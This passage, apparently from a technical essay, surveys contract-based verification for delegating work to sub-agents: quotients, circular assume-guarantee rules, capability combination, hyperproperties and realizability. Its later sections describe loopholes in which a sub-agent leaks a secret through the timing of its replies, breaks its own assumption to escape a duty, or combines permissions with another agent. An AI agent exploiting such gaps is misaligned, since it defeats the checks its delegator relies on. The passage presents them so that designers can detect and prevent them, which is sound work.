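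With the derived requirement, the model picked one of the 12 safe designs. With the mission-only requirement, its first pick happened to be safe, but three of 20 further picks were unsafe. The researchers ran the first of those three on the complete simulated robot, with the actual perception, localization and drive software.

In 30 ordinary scenarios, the unsafe design passed every time, and so did all the others the model had picked. Those 30 clean runs are weak evidence. If the true probability of a bad run is ε, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on ε, at 95% confidence, of

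1 − 0.05^(1/N).

For N = 30 the limit is 0.095, so a design that fails on almost one run in ten could still complete all 30 without a failure. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take 299 clean runs. The limit applies only if the runs are independent and come from the same range of conditions as the robot's real work.

The researchers then searched for conditions in which the neighbours kept their contracts but worked close to the limits. In those conditions, the unsafe design came too near the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once to within 0.14 metres. The design chosen under the derived requirement stayed more than 1.4 metres away in all four of its runs. Because the researchers deliberately searched for difficult conditions, 6 in 22 is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary use. But in all six failures, the parent's contract allowed the environment and every fixed part met its guarantee, so the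 fault was in the requirement that the unsafe design had been chosen to meet.

Those failures came from ignoring a tolerance. To test a preservation obligation, the researchers used a controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second shortly before docking, which breaks an assumption that localization relies on. In every scenario, it passed the mission-only tests and failed the derived ones. In all nine runs on the complete robot, it stopped 0.26 metres from the dock while the software reported a successful arrival. The first version of the researchers' own reference controller had a similar fault. It turned at 1.9 radians per second, and only the derived requirement revealed the problem.

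The task described in ordinary language also produced a safe choice, which met the overall requirement in all 30 ordinary runs and at the contract limits. The description contained the same facts about the neighbours as the derived requirement, and its tests also used stand-ins at their limits. This suggests that supplying the neighbours' assumptions matters more than writing them as formulas, although one choice by one model can't show how often prose would be enough. The quotient's advantage is that a program works out which facts to include, and can do so again when a neighbour's contract changes.

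The researchers checked this on the 288 simplest governors, using an earlier set of 98 scenarios. They changed one neighbour's contract at a time and counted how many designs were safe and how many each requirement allowed.

| Neighbours' contracts | Safe designs | Allowed by the quotient | Allowed by the tightened version | Allowed by the mission-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first stated | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
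| Reports up to 0.80 seconds old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Reports at most 0.20 seconds old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position error at rest up to 0.20 metres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

The quotient allowed exactly as many designs as were safe each time, and the changes didn't affect the mission-only requirement. The tightened version never allowed an unsafe design, but because it uses only what the controller can observe, it rejected half of the safe ones under the original contracts and all of them when reports were slow.

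All of this depends on the neighbours meeting their contracts. Before judging any design, the researchers ran the fixed parts to check their guarantees, and had to change four limits and repair the perception software. When they later delegated perception instead of the controller, a laser scan was lost in the first run on the complete robot, a case no test scenario had included. They added the scenario, and the model's revised code then passed all 30 runs.

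### Computing the promise

A quotient is easy to write down if the contract language has "and", "or" and "not". Damera and colleagues use *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as "the speed stays below 0.5 until the robot is at rest". The quotient of two contracts in this language is also a contract in it. Removing the variables the sub-agent can't observe is harder. For the robot, engineers removed them by hand and a program checked the result.

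Pacti, the tool from Incer and colleagues that checks refinement for linear inequalities, can remove those variables automatically. Each Pacti contract lists the inputs a part receives and the outputs it controls. The assumptions may concern only inputs, and the guarantees only inputs and outputs. The exact quotient usually breaks this rule, so Pacti computes a refinement of the quotient that satisfies it. The universal property ensures that this refinement is still sufficient.

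In the purchasing job, sub-agent 2 cannot see sub-agent 1's spending, so the procedure has to remove it from "the total is at most 100". Sub-agent 1 may spend up to 60 euros, which leaves "sub-agent 2 spends at most 40". The procedure then adds sub-agent 1's assumption, "the number of orders from supplier X is at most 0". The result is the contract that the parent reached earlier by reasoning.

Incer and colleagues also use Pacti to work out how reliably a self-driving car's vision system must detect a pedestrian at a crossing. The car's contract sets a minimum probability of behaving safely, which rises as the car gets closer. The controller's contract relates that probability to the detection rate. At a distance d between 1 and 10, the quotient requires a detection rate of at least 1.02 − 0.063d, which is about 96% at a distance of 1. It also requires at least 60% at every distance, because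 the controller's contract assumes that much, and this is the stricter requirement beyond a distance of about 6.7.

Linear inequalities can't express that something happens "again and again" or "eventually". *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) extends Pacti to a form of temporal logic called GR(1). A GR(1) contract can state what holds at the start, what holds at every step, and what must happen again and again forever. This covers safety properties and one useful kind of liveness property.

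In their emergency braking example, the vehicle follows a speed command to within 0.5 metres per second, and the missing part is the supervisor that issues the commands. The overall contract limits the vehicle's next speed to the distance to the obstacle minus 1, measured over one second. The quotient limits the command to the distance minus 1.5, which leaves room for the vehicle's error. It also adds a liveness requirement that the supervisor keep commanding motion from time to time, because the vehicle's contract assumes that it will. Computing the quotient and a composition of three contracts together took a median of 0.93 seconds.

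These results can be stricter than necessary. Sometimes the weakest sufficient condition has the form "from some moment on, this holds forever", which GR(1) can't express, so the tool returns a stronger one. In tests on random problems, Narter and colleagues found no incorrect results in 16,000 checks. But when the tool looked for a sufficient condition, as it does for a quotient's guarantees, it found the weakest one in only 35.3% of the non-trivial cases.

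The running time depends mostly on how many variables the tool has to remove. In one family of problems with yes-or-no variables, removing two took 0.06 seconds, removing six took 27 seconds, and removing eight took more than ten minutes. Numerical variables were much faster to remove, taking less than 0.8 seconds in every case of up to eight. An exact method based on automata was faster than the new tool when there were many variables to remove. For seven variables, it took 7.8 seconds and the new tool took 137. The exact method was far slower when many conditions had to be met repeatedly, taking 62 seconds for five conditions and over 300 for six, while the new tool took at most 0.36 seconds for up to eight.

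Sometimes no part is fixed yet, and the parent has to write all the contracts at once. Kanno and colleagues study this case for networks of controllers. The overall specification is written in signal temporal logic and is already a list of tasks, one for each agent. The parent chooses how to group the agents. Each group promises to carry out its members' tasks, and may make assumptions about neighbouring agents outside the group.

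They prove that such a split is correct if and only if it meets two conditions. First, whatever a group assumes about a neighbour must follow from that neighbour's own task. Second, there must be no circle of groups in which each assumes something that the group before it can violate.

To see why these conditions are sufficient, suppose every group keeps its contract but one group's assumption fails. By the first condition, some neighbour has missed its task. That neighbour's group kept its contract, so the group's assumption must also have failed because another neighbour missed its task, and so on. Since there are finitely many groups, this chain must eventually return to a group already in it, which the second condition rules out.

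In a simulation of twelve controllers connected in a ring of water tanks, planning for each controller separately took at most 0.34 seconds, but most could not find a plan that was certain to work. Planning for all twelve together succeeded but took 162 seconds. The researchers then divided the controllers into groups of two to four, placing the boundaries so that only controllers with easy tasks had neighbours outside their group. Every group found a plan, and the slowest took 5.4 seconds.

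The parent can regroup the agents in any way without rechecking the split if only one agent makes assumptions that a neighbour could violate, or if all such assumptions are about the same agent. Otherwise, some groupings may contain a circle of assumptions, where each group relies on the next. Every group in the circle can then miss its tasks because its neighbour has missed one, without any of them breaking its contract.

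## Sub-agents that depend on one another

A parent can't always avoid a circle of assumptions. Suppose it is organising a conference and delegates two bookings. Sub-agent 1 books the hall, but should not pay for it if there will be no food. Sub-agent 2 books the caterer, but should not pay for food if there is nowhere to serve it. So sub-agent 1 promises to eventually confirm the hall if sub-agent 2 eventually confirms the caterer, and sub-agent 2 promises the reverse.

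The two bookings may never happen, even though each sub-agent promises exactly what the other assumes. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives a small example of the problem. Two variables, x and y, start at 0. One program waits until y = 1 and then sets x to 1. The other waits until x = 1 and then sets y to 1. Both programs meet their guarantees, since x eventually becomes 1 if y does, and y does if x does. But each can wait forever for the other. In the same way, both sub-agents can satisfy their contracts without booking anything.

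The composition formula exposes this gap. Let X be the set of behaviours in which x eventually becomes 1, and Y the set in which y does. The two saturated contracts are (Y, X ∪ ¬Y) and (X, Y ∪ ¬X). Their joint guarantee contains the behaviours in which both variables become 1 and those in which neither does. The formula then gives the joint assumption

(X ∩ Y) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) = X ∪ Y,

which means that at least one of the variables eventually becomes 1. In effect, the pair promises that if either variable changes, both will.

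The parent's contract assumes nothing and guarantees that both variables become 1. The composition does not refine this contract, because its assumption would have to include every behaviour, and X ∪ Y excludes the one in which neither variable ever changes. The composition's guarantee also fails, because it allows that same behaviour.

### Why safety can be rescued

Once both bookings are in place, the parent wants to keep them. Each sub-agent now promises never to cancel, provided the other never cancels. Never cancelling is a safety property, so a circular argument can work here, but only if the promises include timing conditions.

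The refinement check still fails without timing. If sub-agent 1 cancels the hall on Monday, sub-agent 2 has an excuse to cancel the caterer on Tuesday, and that cancellation then gives sub-agent 1 an excuse for having cancelled the hall.

Abadi and Lamport close this loophole in *Conjoining Specifications* by requiring a one-step lead. If the other sub-agent has kept its guarantee for the first n moments, this one must keep its own for the first n + 1. They also define a weaker form, in which the guarantee must hold only as long as the assumption does. The table shows the histories in which both sub-agents have kept their contracts under each form.

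| What happens | Plain "if" | "As long as" | "One step longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cancels | kept | kept | kept |
| Both cancel at the same moment | kept | kept | broken |
| One cancels, then the other | kept | broken | broken |
| Only one cancels | broken | broken | broken |

With the one-step form, induction over time proves both promises. At the first moment, n is 0, so each sub-agent must keep its promise unconditionally. If both have kept their promises for n moments, each must keep its own for n + 1. So neither ever cancels, because the first to cancel would do so after both had kept their promises at every earlier moment, which its contract forbids.

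The parent can confirm this with the composition formula by moving the condition into the guarantee. Each contract then assumes nothing and guarantees that its sub-agent's promise lasts at least one step longer than the other's. The joint assumption is the set of all behaviours, and the joint guarantee contains only those in which neither sub-agent cancels, so the refinement check succeeds.

The stricter form should be no harder to implement. Abadi and Lamport argue that a worker could exploit the plain "if" only by predicting that its environment would later break the assumption. A worker doesn't control its environment, so they conclude that it can't make this prediction and that the same implementations satisfy both forms. If the workers never act in the same step, "as long as" is also enough.

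Timing can't justify the original promises about confirming the bookings, because a failure to confirm has no first moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission" and illustrate the difference with two programs that share variables c and d, both initially 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Together they satisfy the circular promise that c and d always equal 0, but not the circular promise that c and d eventually equal 1.

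A deadline turns the promise to confirm into a safety property, but each promise still depends on the other. Suppose each sub-agent promises to confirm by noon if the other does. Under "as long as", both can miss the deadline together without breaking their contracts. Under "one step longer", each must confirm by noon even if it has heard nothing from the other, so a sub-agent that intends to wait can't accept the contract. The parent can fix this by staggering the deadlines. Sub-agent 1 promises unconditionally to confirm the hall by eleven, and sub-agent 2 promises to confirm the caterer by noon if the hall was confirmed by eleven.

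### Conditions for a circular proof

The first theorem of this kind that Abadi and Lamport know of comes from Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*. It concerns processes that communicate only by sending messages. Each process has an assumption and a guarantee about the sequence of messages so far. The guarantee must hold before any message, and it must still hold after the next message if the assumption held of every shorter sequence. This builds in the one-step lead. As Stark (1986), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, restates the theorem, two checks are then enough:

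- The guarantees of all the parts together imply the guarantee of the whole.
- Those guarantees, together with the assumption of the whole, imply the assumption of every part.

*Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) extended the method to liveness. Its safety rules use induction on the number of messages, and its liveness proofs resemble proofs that a program terminates.

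In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport prove a more general theorem that doesn't depend on any particular programming language. The theorem requires every assumption to be a safety property that restricts only the worker's environment. The safety part of each guarantee must restrict only the worker's own actions, and the workers must be distinct. The main check is that each worker's assumption follows from the assumption of the whole system together with the safety parts of all the guarantees. The guarantees may include liveness properties, but a proof of the assumptions can't use them.

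The restriction on who controls what is essential. Suppose two cleaners each promise that the kitchen will stay clean, provided the kitchen stays clean. Even someone who never cleans can keep that promise, so without the restriction, the rule would "prove" that any two workers keep the kitchen clean. The restriction prevents this by barring the cleaners from using the same property both as a limit on their own actions and as an assumption about everyone else's.

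The later theorem, in *Conjoining Specifications*, also allows the whole system to have its own assumption. The system's guarantee must then hold one step longer than that assumption. In practice, the parts' assumptions must again be safety properties. If a worker relies on its environment to make progress, that condition goes into the worker's guarantee, as in "if the supplier eventually answers, I eventually order". Writing the promises about x and y this way doesn't produce a false proof, because the theorem requires the guarantees together to imply that both variables become 1, and they don't.

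Abadi and Lamport use a program that computes a greatest common divisor to show what a sound circular argument can achieve. Two processes share the numbers a and b. Whenever a is larger, the first process subtracts b from a, and whenever b is larger, the second subtracts a from b. If the numbers start at 12 and 18, both become 6. Suppose an engineer changes the first process so that it copies b into private memory and subtracts the copy a moment later. This is correct only if b doesn't change while a is larger. A similar change to the second process is correct only if a doesn't change while b is larger.

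Each new process therefore relies on the other. But the original specifications forbid the changes that would cause trouble, so the engineer can check each new process against the other's specification without studying its new code. A parent can do the same when it replaces two interdependent sub-agents.

### Circular promises about progress

Stark's rule allows liveness assumptions if every circle of dependence is broken somewhere. For every pair of parts, the engineer writes down a condition that the first must meet for the second. In every possible run, at least one of the conditions in each circle must hold. The engineer has to show this separately, because the circular promises don't establish it. Stark applies the rule to a ring of processes that pass round a single token, which gives its holder the exclusive right to run protected code. Each process relies on its neighbour to pass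 the token on, but the process that has the token breaks the circle because it doesn't need to wait for a neighbour.

Ordering events in time can sometimes resolve circular assumptions. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* considers a processor that works on several instructions at once. An instruction can't finish until its inputs arrive, and those inputs are the results of other instructions. To prove that inputs always arrive, an engineer must assume that instructions finish, and vice versa.

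The instruction that produces an input always enters the processor at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. So the proof for instructions arriving at time t only needs to assume results for those that arrived by t − 1. McMillan's rule requires every circle of assumptions to include at least one such delay, and every property in the circle to have the form "at every moment, p". p can itself be a liveness property, such as "if an instruction is waiting now, it will eventually finish". Using this rule, a program took 3.2 seconds on a 1990s computer to prove that every instruction finishes, for any number of registers and execution units.

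The rule correctly gives no proof for Rushby's two waiting programs. At the first moment, an engineer has nothing earlier to assume, so they would have to prove that one of the variables eventually becomes 1 without relying on the other. Two sub-agents that answer each other's questions could pass the test if each answer depends only on answers to earlier questions.

Rushby describes a real system with this structure, the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for networks of computers. The computers can synchronise their clocks only if they agree on which of them belong to the group, and they can agree on that only if their clocks are synchronised. The dependence isn't circular, because synchronisation and membership each depend on the other in the previous round. Rushby also used a proof assistant to check that McMillan's rule is sound, and the proof is a short induction over time.

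A sound rule may fail to prove something true. Namjoshi and Trefler showed that several circular rules have this limitation, and gave a new one that doesn't. They also showed how to convert proofs efficiently between their circular rules and non-circular ones. So if a circular proof fails, the sub-agents may still work together correctly, and the parent may need a different rule or an extra fact about which sub-agent moves first.

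### Harm that no single part causes

Two sub-agents can also cause harm together even when neither relies on the other. Suppose sub-agent 1 can add suppliers to a company's accounts system but can't pay them, and sub-agent 2 can approve payments to any supplier in the system but can't add one. Together they can pay a supplier that doesn't exist, which neither could do alone.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models this with *capabilities* and rules for combining them. Under each rule, an agent or group with all the capabilities on one list can obtain those on another. The *closure* of a set of capabilities is everything obtainable from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Spera proves that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

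The smallest example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together unlock f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can reach f. The rule has to require two capabilities at once, because if every rule required only one, any route to f would start from a single capability, and the agent holding it would be unsafe alone.

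Spera then looked for such joint dependencies in 900 trajectories, which are records of tasks carried out with several software tools, and found them in 383 (42.6%). The rate was 47.4% in the ToolBench benchmark and 36.5% in TaskBench.

A joint dependency can be harmless. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, a program can find the best price only when it has the customer's profile, the available flights and the available hotels. The 42.6% includes ordinary planning steps like this one. Spera notes that the data don't show that any safety incident occurred. They also don't show how often a combination would make something forbidden possible, or how often its parts would belong to different agents.

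The count is also provisional. TaskBench comes with labelled dependencies, but an automatic rule inferred those in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the ToolBench sample by hand and agreed well (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). Tests on two further datasets were still pending. Spera works at a company and says a provisional patent covers the methods.

Spera correctly concludes from the theorem that checking each component alone and then combining them gives no formal guarantee that the whole is safe. But the term "non-compositional" can suggest more than the theorem proves. A designer using contract theory composes the parts' contracts and checks the result against the parent's, rather than inferring that the whole is safe because each part is safe alone. In the accounts example, the contracts "only add suppliers" and "only approve payments" together allow a payment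 to an invented supplier, so the refinement check fails before any work starts.

A contract can rule out this combination by explicitly forbidding it. The parent can forbid sub-agent 2 to approve payments to any supplier that sub-agent 1 added, and handle those approvals itself. If sub-agent 1 is the only possible source of invented suppliers, the combined contracts guarantee that nobody pays one. A clause that restricts both sub-agents equally can fail. If each promises not to use its capability once the other has used its own, both can act at the same moment without breaking their promises. It is safer for one of them to promise not to use its capability whether or not the other has acted.

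Spera's framework includes a joint check of its own. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a *minimal unsafe set*, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. There appears to be a fast way to decide whether a given set is minimal in this sense. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so it is enough to compute the closure of the whole set, and then the closure with each capability removed in turn. For a set of 20 capabilities, that takes 21 computations, and Spera's own algorithm does each one in time proportional to the size of the rules. Spera's statement that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is likely to exist, therefore appears to be a mistake.

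Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take a lot of computation, because there may be so many. If f requires 20 ingredients and either of two capabilities can supply each one, there are 2²⁰ such sets, more than a million. A parent that knows the rules can instead pool the agents' capabilities, compute one closure and check it for anything forbidden.

The harder requirement is knowing the rules. Spera's auditing tools, like a contract, can exclude a harmful combination only if somebody has written down the rule that produces it. If the rule is missing, the joint check passes, and the two agents can still reach the forbidden result. Spera's abstract presents the theorem as, to the author's knowledge, the first formal proof that safety is non-compositional when capabilities combine in this way. Spera concedes in the discussion of related work that the underlying phenomenon is "not a new mathematical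 observation". Logicians had met it in systems of if-then rules by the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions to gain more access. Spera claims novelty for the treatment of AI agents and the auditing tools.

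## What a valid refinement does not rule out

The parent can get a bad result even when the refinement check succeeds. The sub-agent may leak a secret, accept a contract nobody can fulfil, or escape its duties by making its own assumption fail. In each case, the offered contract still refines the request, because it accepts every environment the parent asked for and allows no behaviour the parent ruled out.

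### Leaking a secret

Suppose the parent's budget is either low or high, and suppliers shouldn't find out which. A sub-agent that knows the budget has to answer a supplier's email, and its contract lets it reply in the morning or the afternoon. It replies in the morning when the budget is low and in the afternoon when it is high. Both replies satisfy the contract, but a supplier who knows this habit can work out the budget from the time of the reply.

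If a behaviour is a budget paired with a time, the contract allows all four pairs. The sub-agent produces only (low, morning) and (high, afternoon), which is a subset, so it implements the contract. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a similar example. A system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and one refinement always outputs the secret bit.

A stricter test of individual behaviours wouldn't help, because whether (low, morning) reveals anything depends on whether (high, morning) could also have happened. A sub-agent that always answers in the morning leaks nothing, and neither does one that always answers in the afternoon. Any property of individual behaviours that both satisfy must allow all four pairs, so the leaking sub-agent satisfies it too.

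Clarkson and Schneider therefore define a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of behaviours. A system with behaviours T satisfies an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P, but it satisfies a hyperproperty H if T ∈ H, so the test applies to the whole set at once. A limit on an average over all possible runs is also a hyperproperty, and ordinary properties can't express it.

Refinement preserves a hyperproperty exactly when the hyperproperty is *subset-closed*, meaning that if it contains a set of behaviours, it also contains every subset of that set. Every ordinary property is subset-closed, but the requirement that each answer be possible with each budget is not, because it depends on certain behaviours existing, and a refinement may remove them.

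Some forms of secrecy are subset-closed. *Observational determinism* requires that two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start look the same throughout. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates this, so every refinement preserves it. But it forbids any free choice that an outsider can see. The email contract violates it because the answer may come at either of two times. To satisfy it, the parent would have to fix the time before delegating or let it depend only on public information.

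Observational determinism is also relatively easy to check, because two runs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfies a hyperproperty of this kind exactly when two copies of the system, run side by side, satisfy a corresponding safety property. The same method works with k copies when showing a violation takes up to k runs. For example, if a system holds a secret split into k shares and outputs one share per run, it takes k runs to show that it gives away all the shares.

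Computer scientists call the general problem the *refinement paradox*. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. This seems right about the email contract, which happened to hide the budget without requiring anyone to hide it. The parent still needs a way to require that the budget stay hidden.

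### Refinements that keep secrets

Free choice in a contract can have two meanings. If the contract leaves open when an answer goes out, the parent may not care about the time, or may want it to be unpredictable. Ordinary refinement assumes that the parent doesn't care. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) removes the ambiguity with a programming language that has both free choices and coin tosses. A refinement may settle a free choice in any way, but it can't replace a fair coin toss with a secret bit. The drawback is that the sub-agent must then toss the coin and can't answer every email in the morning, although that would be equally safe.

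Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* instead changes the definition of refinement so that an implementation never gives an adversary more access to hidden information than its specification does. The method tracks the *shadow*, the set of secret values still possible given what an outsider has seen. After a morning email, the contract's shadow is {low, high}. An implementation's shadow must contain at least these values. The leaking sub-agent's shadow is {low}, so it fails, while a sub-agent that always answers in the morning passes.

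In *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework*, Kammüller (2024) shows that the shadow condition is equivalent to *noninterference*, a classical definition of secrecy, and uses this to derive conditions for secure refinement. But preserving ignorance can make proofs harder to combine. *On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* studies refinements that may also change how a program represents its data and what outsiders can observe. In that setting, secure refinements of two consecutive steps don't necessarily give a secure refinement of the whole sequence. The paper proposes fixing this by adding conditions that relate pairs of runs before and after each step.

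Sensible-looking rules can leak secrets too. *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) gives an abstract example with two public events and one secret event, each happening at most once, in any order. Suppose the public events are advertising a job and renting an office, and the secret event is signing a big client. A manager adds the rule that the company rents an office only after it has advertised the job or signed the client. Anyone who sees a new office but no advertisement now knows that the company has signed the client.

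Mantel provides two operations that repair such a refinement. One forbids more than the manager asked for, so the company may rent an office only after advertising, whether or not it has signed the client. The other refuses part of the request, so the company may still rent an office at any time. Both preserve secrecy and ordinary safety properties. Before using them, an engineer must prove the original specification secure by grouping the states that an outsider can't tell apart. Mantel argues that leaving security until the end is worse, because blocking the leaks then may make the finished system useless.

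These leaks also occur in real designs. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a message service in which program 1 may send information to program 2, but not the reverse. One version returns an error to program 1 if program 2's message queue is full, so program 2 can signal to program 1 by letting its queue fill up or by emptying it. A secure version discards the message without telling program 1. Under an ordinary definition of refinement, both versions refine the same specification.

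A second leak is temporary. The insecure version adds 1 to a counter before checking whether the sender has permission, then subtracts it if the sender does not. The final state is correct, but a program running at the same time can see the counter change. Sun and colleagues therefore compare the implementation with the specification step by step. Each step must either leave everything outsiders can see unchanged or match a step in the specification that the security policy treats the same way.

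Sun and colleagues used this method on the multicore version of ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems. That version contained two hidden channels that researchers had already reported in the single-core version. They then proved a corrected version secure, and found that this took little more work than an ordinary refinement proof. Their proofs cover information that programs can read from the system's state, but not information carried by timing, so they wouldn't detect the sub-agent that reveals the budget through the timing of its answers.

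### Contracts about whole systems

The parent can also make secrecy part of the contract. *Hypercontracts* (Incer, Benveniste and colleagues, 2021) defines a contract as a set of acceptable environments and a set of acceptable implementations, where each implementation is a whole set of behaviours. Refinement keeps its usual form, but the parent can now exclude the leaking sub-agent from the acceptable implementations while keeping the two harmless ones.

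Composition and the quotient still work. In one example from the research, a system receives a secret number and a public number, and its output to ordinary users must depend only on the public one. One existing part computes some function of the public number when the secret is zero, and another computes the same function when the secret is not zero. Each may output anything in the other case. The quotient gives the requirement for the missing part, which a simple switch can meet by passing on the first part's output when the secret is zero and the second part's output otherwise. The switch reads the secret, but its output is always the value of that function, so it reveals nothing about the secret.

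The drawback of hyperproperties is their size. The four behaviours in the email example form 16 possible sets of behaviours, and those sets form 65,536 possible hyperproperties. Incer and colleagues shorten the representation of subset-closed hyperproperties by listing only the largest allowed implementations. If one list has k entries and another has k′, their composition has at most k × k′, but a quotient can have up to kᵏ′. With ten entries in each list, the composition has at most 100 entries and the quotient can have up to ten billion.

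Even one list can be very long. Suppose a system has five bits of public input and must output one bit that depends only on them. There are 32 possible public inputs and two possible outputs for each, so the list has 2³² entries, one for each possible function. That is more than four billion. In practice, the parent needs to describe the list with a formula rather than write it out.

Incer and colleagues also warn that refining a hypercontract can leave it with no implementations. Ordinary contracts have a similar problem, which is harder to notice because the contract may look consistent.

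### Promises that need foresight

Suppose a conference organiser asks a sub-agent to order exactly as many dinners as there will be guests. The caterer needs the order at noon, and the guests arrive at seven. For any number of guests there is a correct order, so the contract is consistent. But the sub-agent has to order before it knows the number, so it can't guarantee that the order will be correct.

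The smallest version of this contract is "output now what the input will be next", where each input and output is a single bit. A *strategy* is a rule that chooses each output from the inputs seen so far. A contract is *realizable* if some strategy meets the guarantee for every sequence of inputs that satisfies the assumption. The order of the choices matters:

- For every sequence of inputs, there is a sequence of outputs that meets the guarantee. This is true here.
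- There is one strategy that meets the guarantee for every sequence of inputs. This is false here, because whatever bit the strategy outputs first, the next input may be the opposite one.

The refinement check doesn't test whether a contract can be fulfilled. Any agent can fulfil the contract "output any bit". The contract "output the next input" refines it, because it accepts the same environments and allows fewer behaviours, but an agent can't fulfil it without knowing the input in advance. A parent that keeps tightening a contract can therefore make it impossible to fulfil, even though every step passes the check.

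The extreme case is a worker with no behaviours. The empty set is a subset of every guarantee, so this worker formally implements every contract. For systems with inputs and outputs, Incer and colleagues exclude it by requiring components to be *receptive*. A receptive component must be able to receive any further inputs after any history it can display. No receptive component can implement "output the next input", because after it outputs 0, it must still be able to receive 1.

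Many *reactive synthesis* tools, which build strategies automatically, report only that such a contract is unrealizable. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, argue that a good system should still try. In one example, the system must repeatedly send a signal one step before an input arrives. It can't force the input to arrive, but if it signals at every step, it succeeds as long as inputs keep arriving, whereas it always fails if it never signals.

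One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds in every case where the other does and in at least one case where the other doesn't. A parent with an unrealizable goal can give "do your best" an exact meaning by asking for a strategy that no other strategy dominates. This doesn't guarantee success, but it rules out a sub-agent that gives up.

### Agents that see different things

A sub-agent also can't respond to events it can't see. If there is only one agent and it sees every input, a program can decide whether a contract in temporal logic is realizable, although this may take time doubly exponential in the contract's length. *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) proves that the problem is undecidable in general for several processors connected in a given way. No algorithm can always determine whether there are finite-state programs, one for each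 processor, that together meet the contract whatever inputs arrive. This is true even for two processors, if each receives inputs that the other can't see.

The proof resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms. Each processor receives private signals, and at each signal it must output the next stage of some chosen computation. If both have received the same number of signals, their outputs must match. If one is a single signal ahead, its output must follow from the other's by one step of the computation. Neither processor can detect how many signals the other has received, so they can guarantee meeting these requirements only by outputting the true stages in order. The specification also requires the computation to finish. Suitable programs therefore exist exactly when the computation halts, and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide, for every computation, whether it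 halts.

The problem becomes decidable if the processes can be ranked by how much information they have. *Synthesizing distributed systems* covers processes arranged in a line, with information flowing in one direction. An algorithm exists for this case, but its running time can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. More generally, the problem is decidable unless there is an *information fork*, a pair of processes that each have information the other lacks. The problem is also decidable for every arrangement of processes for one class of specifications, which never refer to the next step and assume only safety properties.

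A parent can remove an information fork by sending one sub-agent everything that the other sees. That may conflict with secrecy, for example if one sub-agent handles medical records and the other handles complaints from suppliers. The parent can instead ask only for strategies that do at least as well as any alternative in every situation. Bloem and colleagues report work by Werner Damm and Bernd Finkbeiner showing that this version of the problem is decidable for several processes if the specification is known to have such strategies, even in some cases where the original problem is undecidable.

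A parent can check a division of work it already has by testing whether the contracts refine its own and whether each sub-agent can fulfil its contract alone. But finding a division is undecidable, so no general method will always either find one that works or prove that none exists. If several attempts fail, the parent may not be able to tell whether to keep looking.

### Whose choices a refinement removes

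Ordinary inclusion does not distinguish between removing the sub-agent's choices and removing the environment's. If the original specification is "output any bit", the refinement "always output 0" removes only the sub-agent's choices. The refinement "output the next input" also removes the environment's choices, because once the sub-agent has output 0, the next input is no longer allowed to be 1.

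Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger, Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi took this into account in *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998). Their *alternating simulation* compares two specifications as games. For every move the sub-agent can make under the new specification, the old one must allow a matching move. For every reply the environment could make to that matching move under the old specification, the new one must allow a matching reply. The same must hold from the resulting positions onwards. These are the two directions of contract refinement, applied at every step rather than once to complete behaviours.

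The table compares three refinements of "output any bit", and also shows whether each would keep the inputs secret.

| New contract | Allows only old behaviours | Passes the alternating check | Keeps the inputs secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Output the previous input | yes | yes | no |
| Output the next input | yes | no | no |

Alternating simulation also preserves the results that everyone else can force. Suppose the parent could force some result under the old specification, whatever the sub-agent did. Each move the sub-agent can make under the new specification matches an old move. The parent has a winning reply to that old move, and the new specification allows a matching reply, so the parent can still force the result.

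The check takes polynomial time in the size of the two specifications. A related check compares whole strategies instead of single moves and is EXPTIME-complete, so it needs exponential time in the worst case. Neither check gives the environment any new power. If the original contract let the sub-agent stop others from doing their work, its refinements may also allow this.

### Making the assumption fail

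Bloem and colleagues describe a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep this promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Under a saturated contract, both count as success.

The refinement check detects when a sub-agent's action can break an assumption, provided the parent's contract doesn't share that assumption. In the purchasing job, the check led to the preservation obligation not to order from supplier X. But the parent's contract also assumes that prices run at most 10% over the quotes, so the check can miss an action that breaks this assumption. Suppose sub-agent 2 places an order so large that the suppliers raise their prices to 15% over the quotes. Then neither the sub-agent's spending limit nor the parent's applies.

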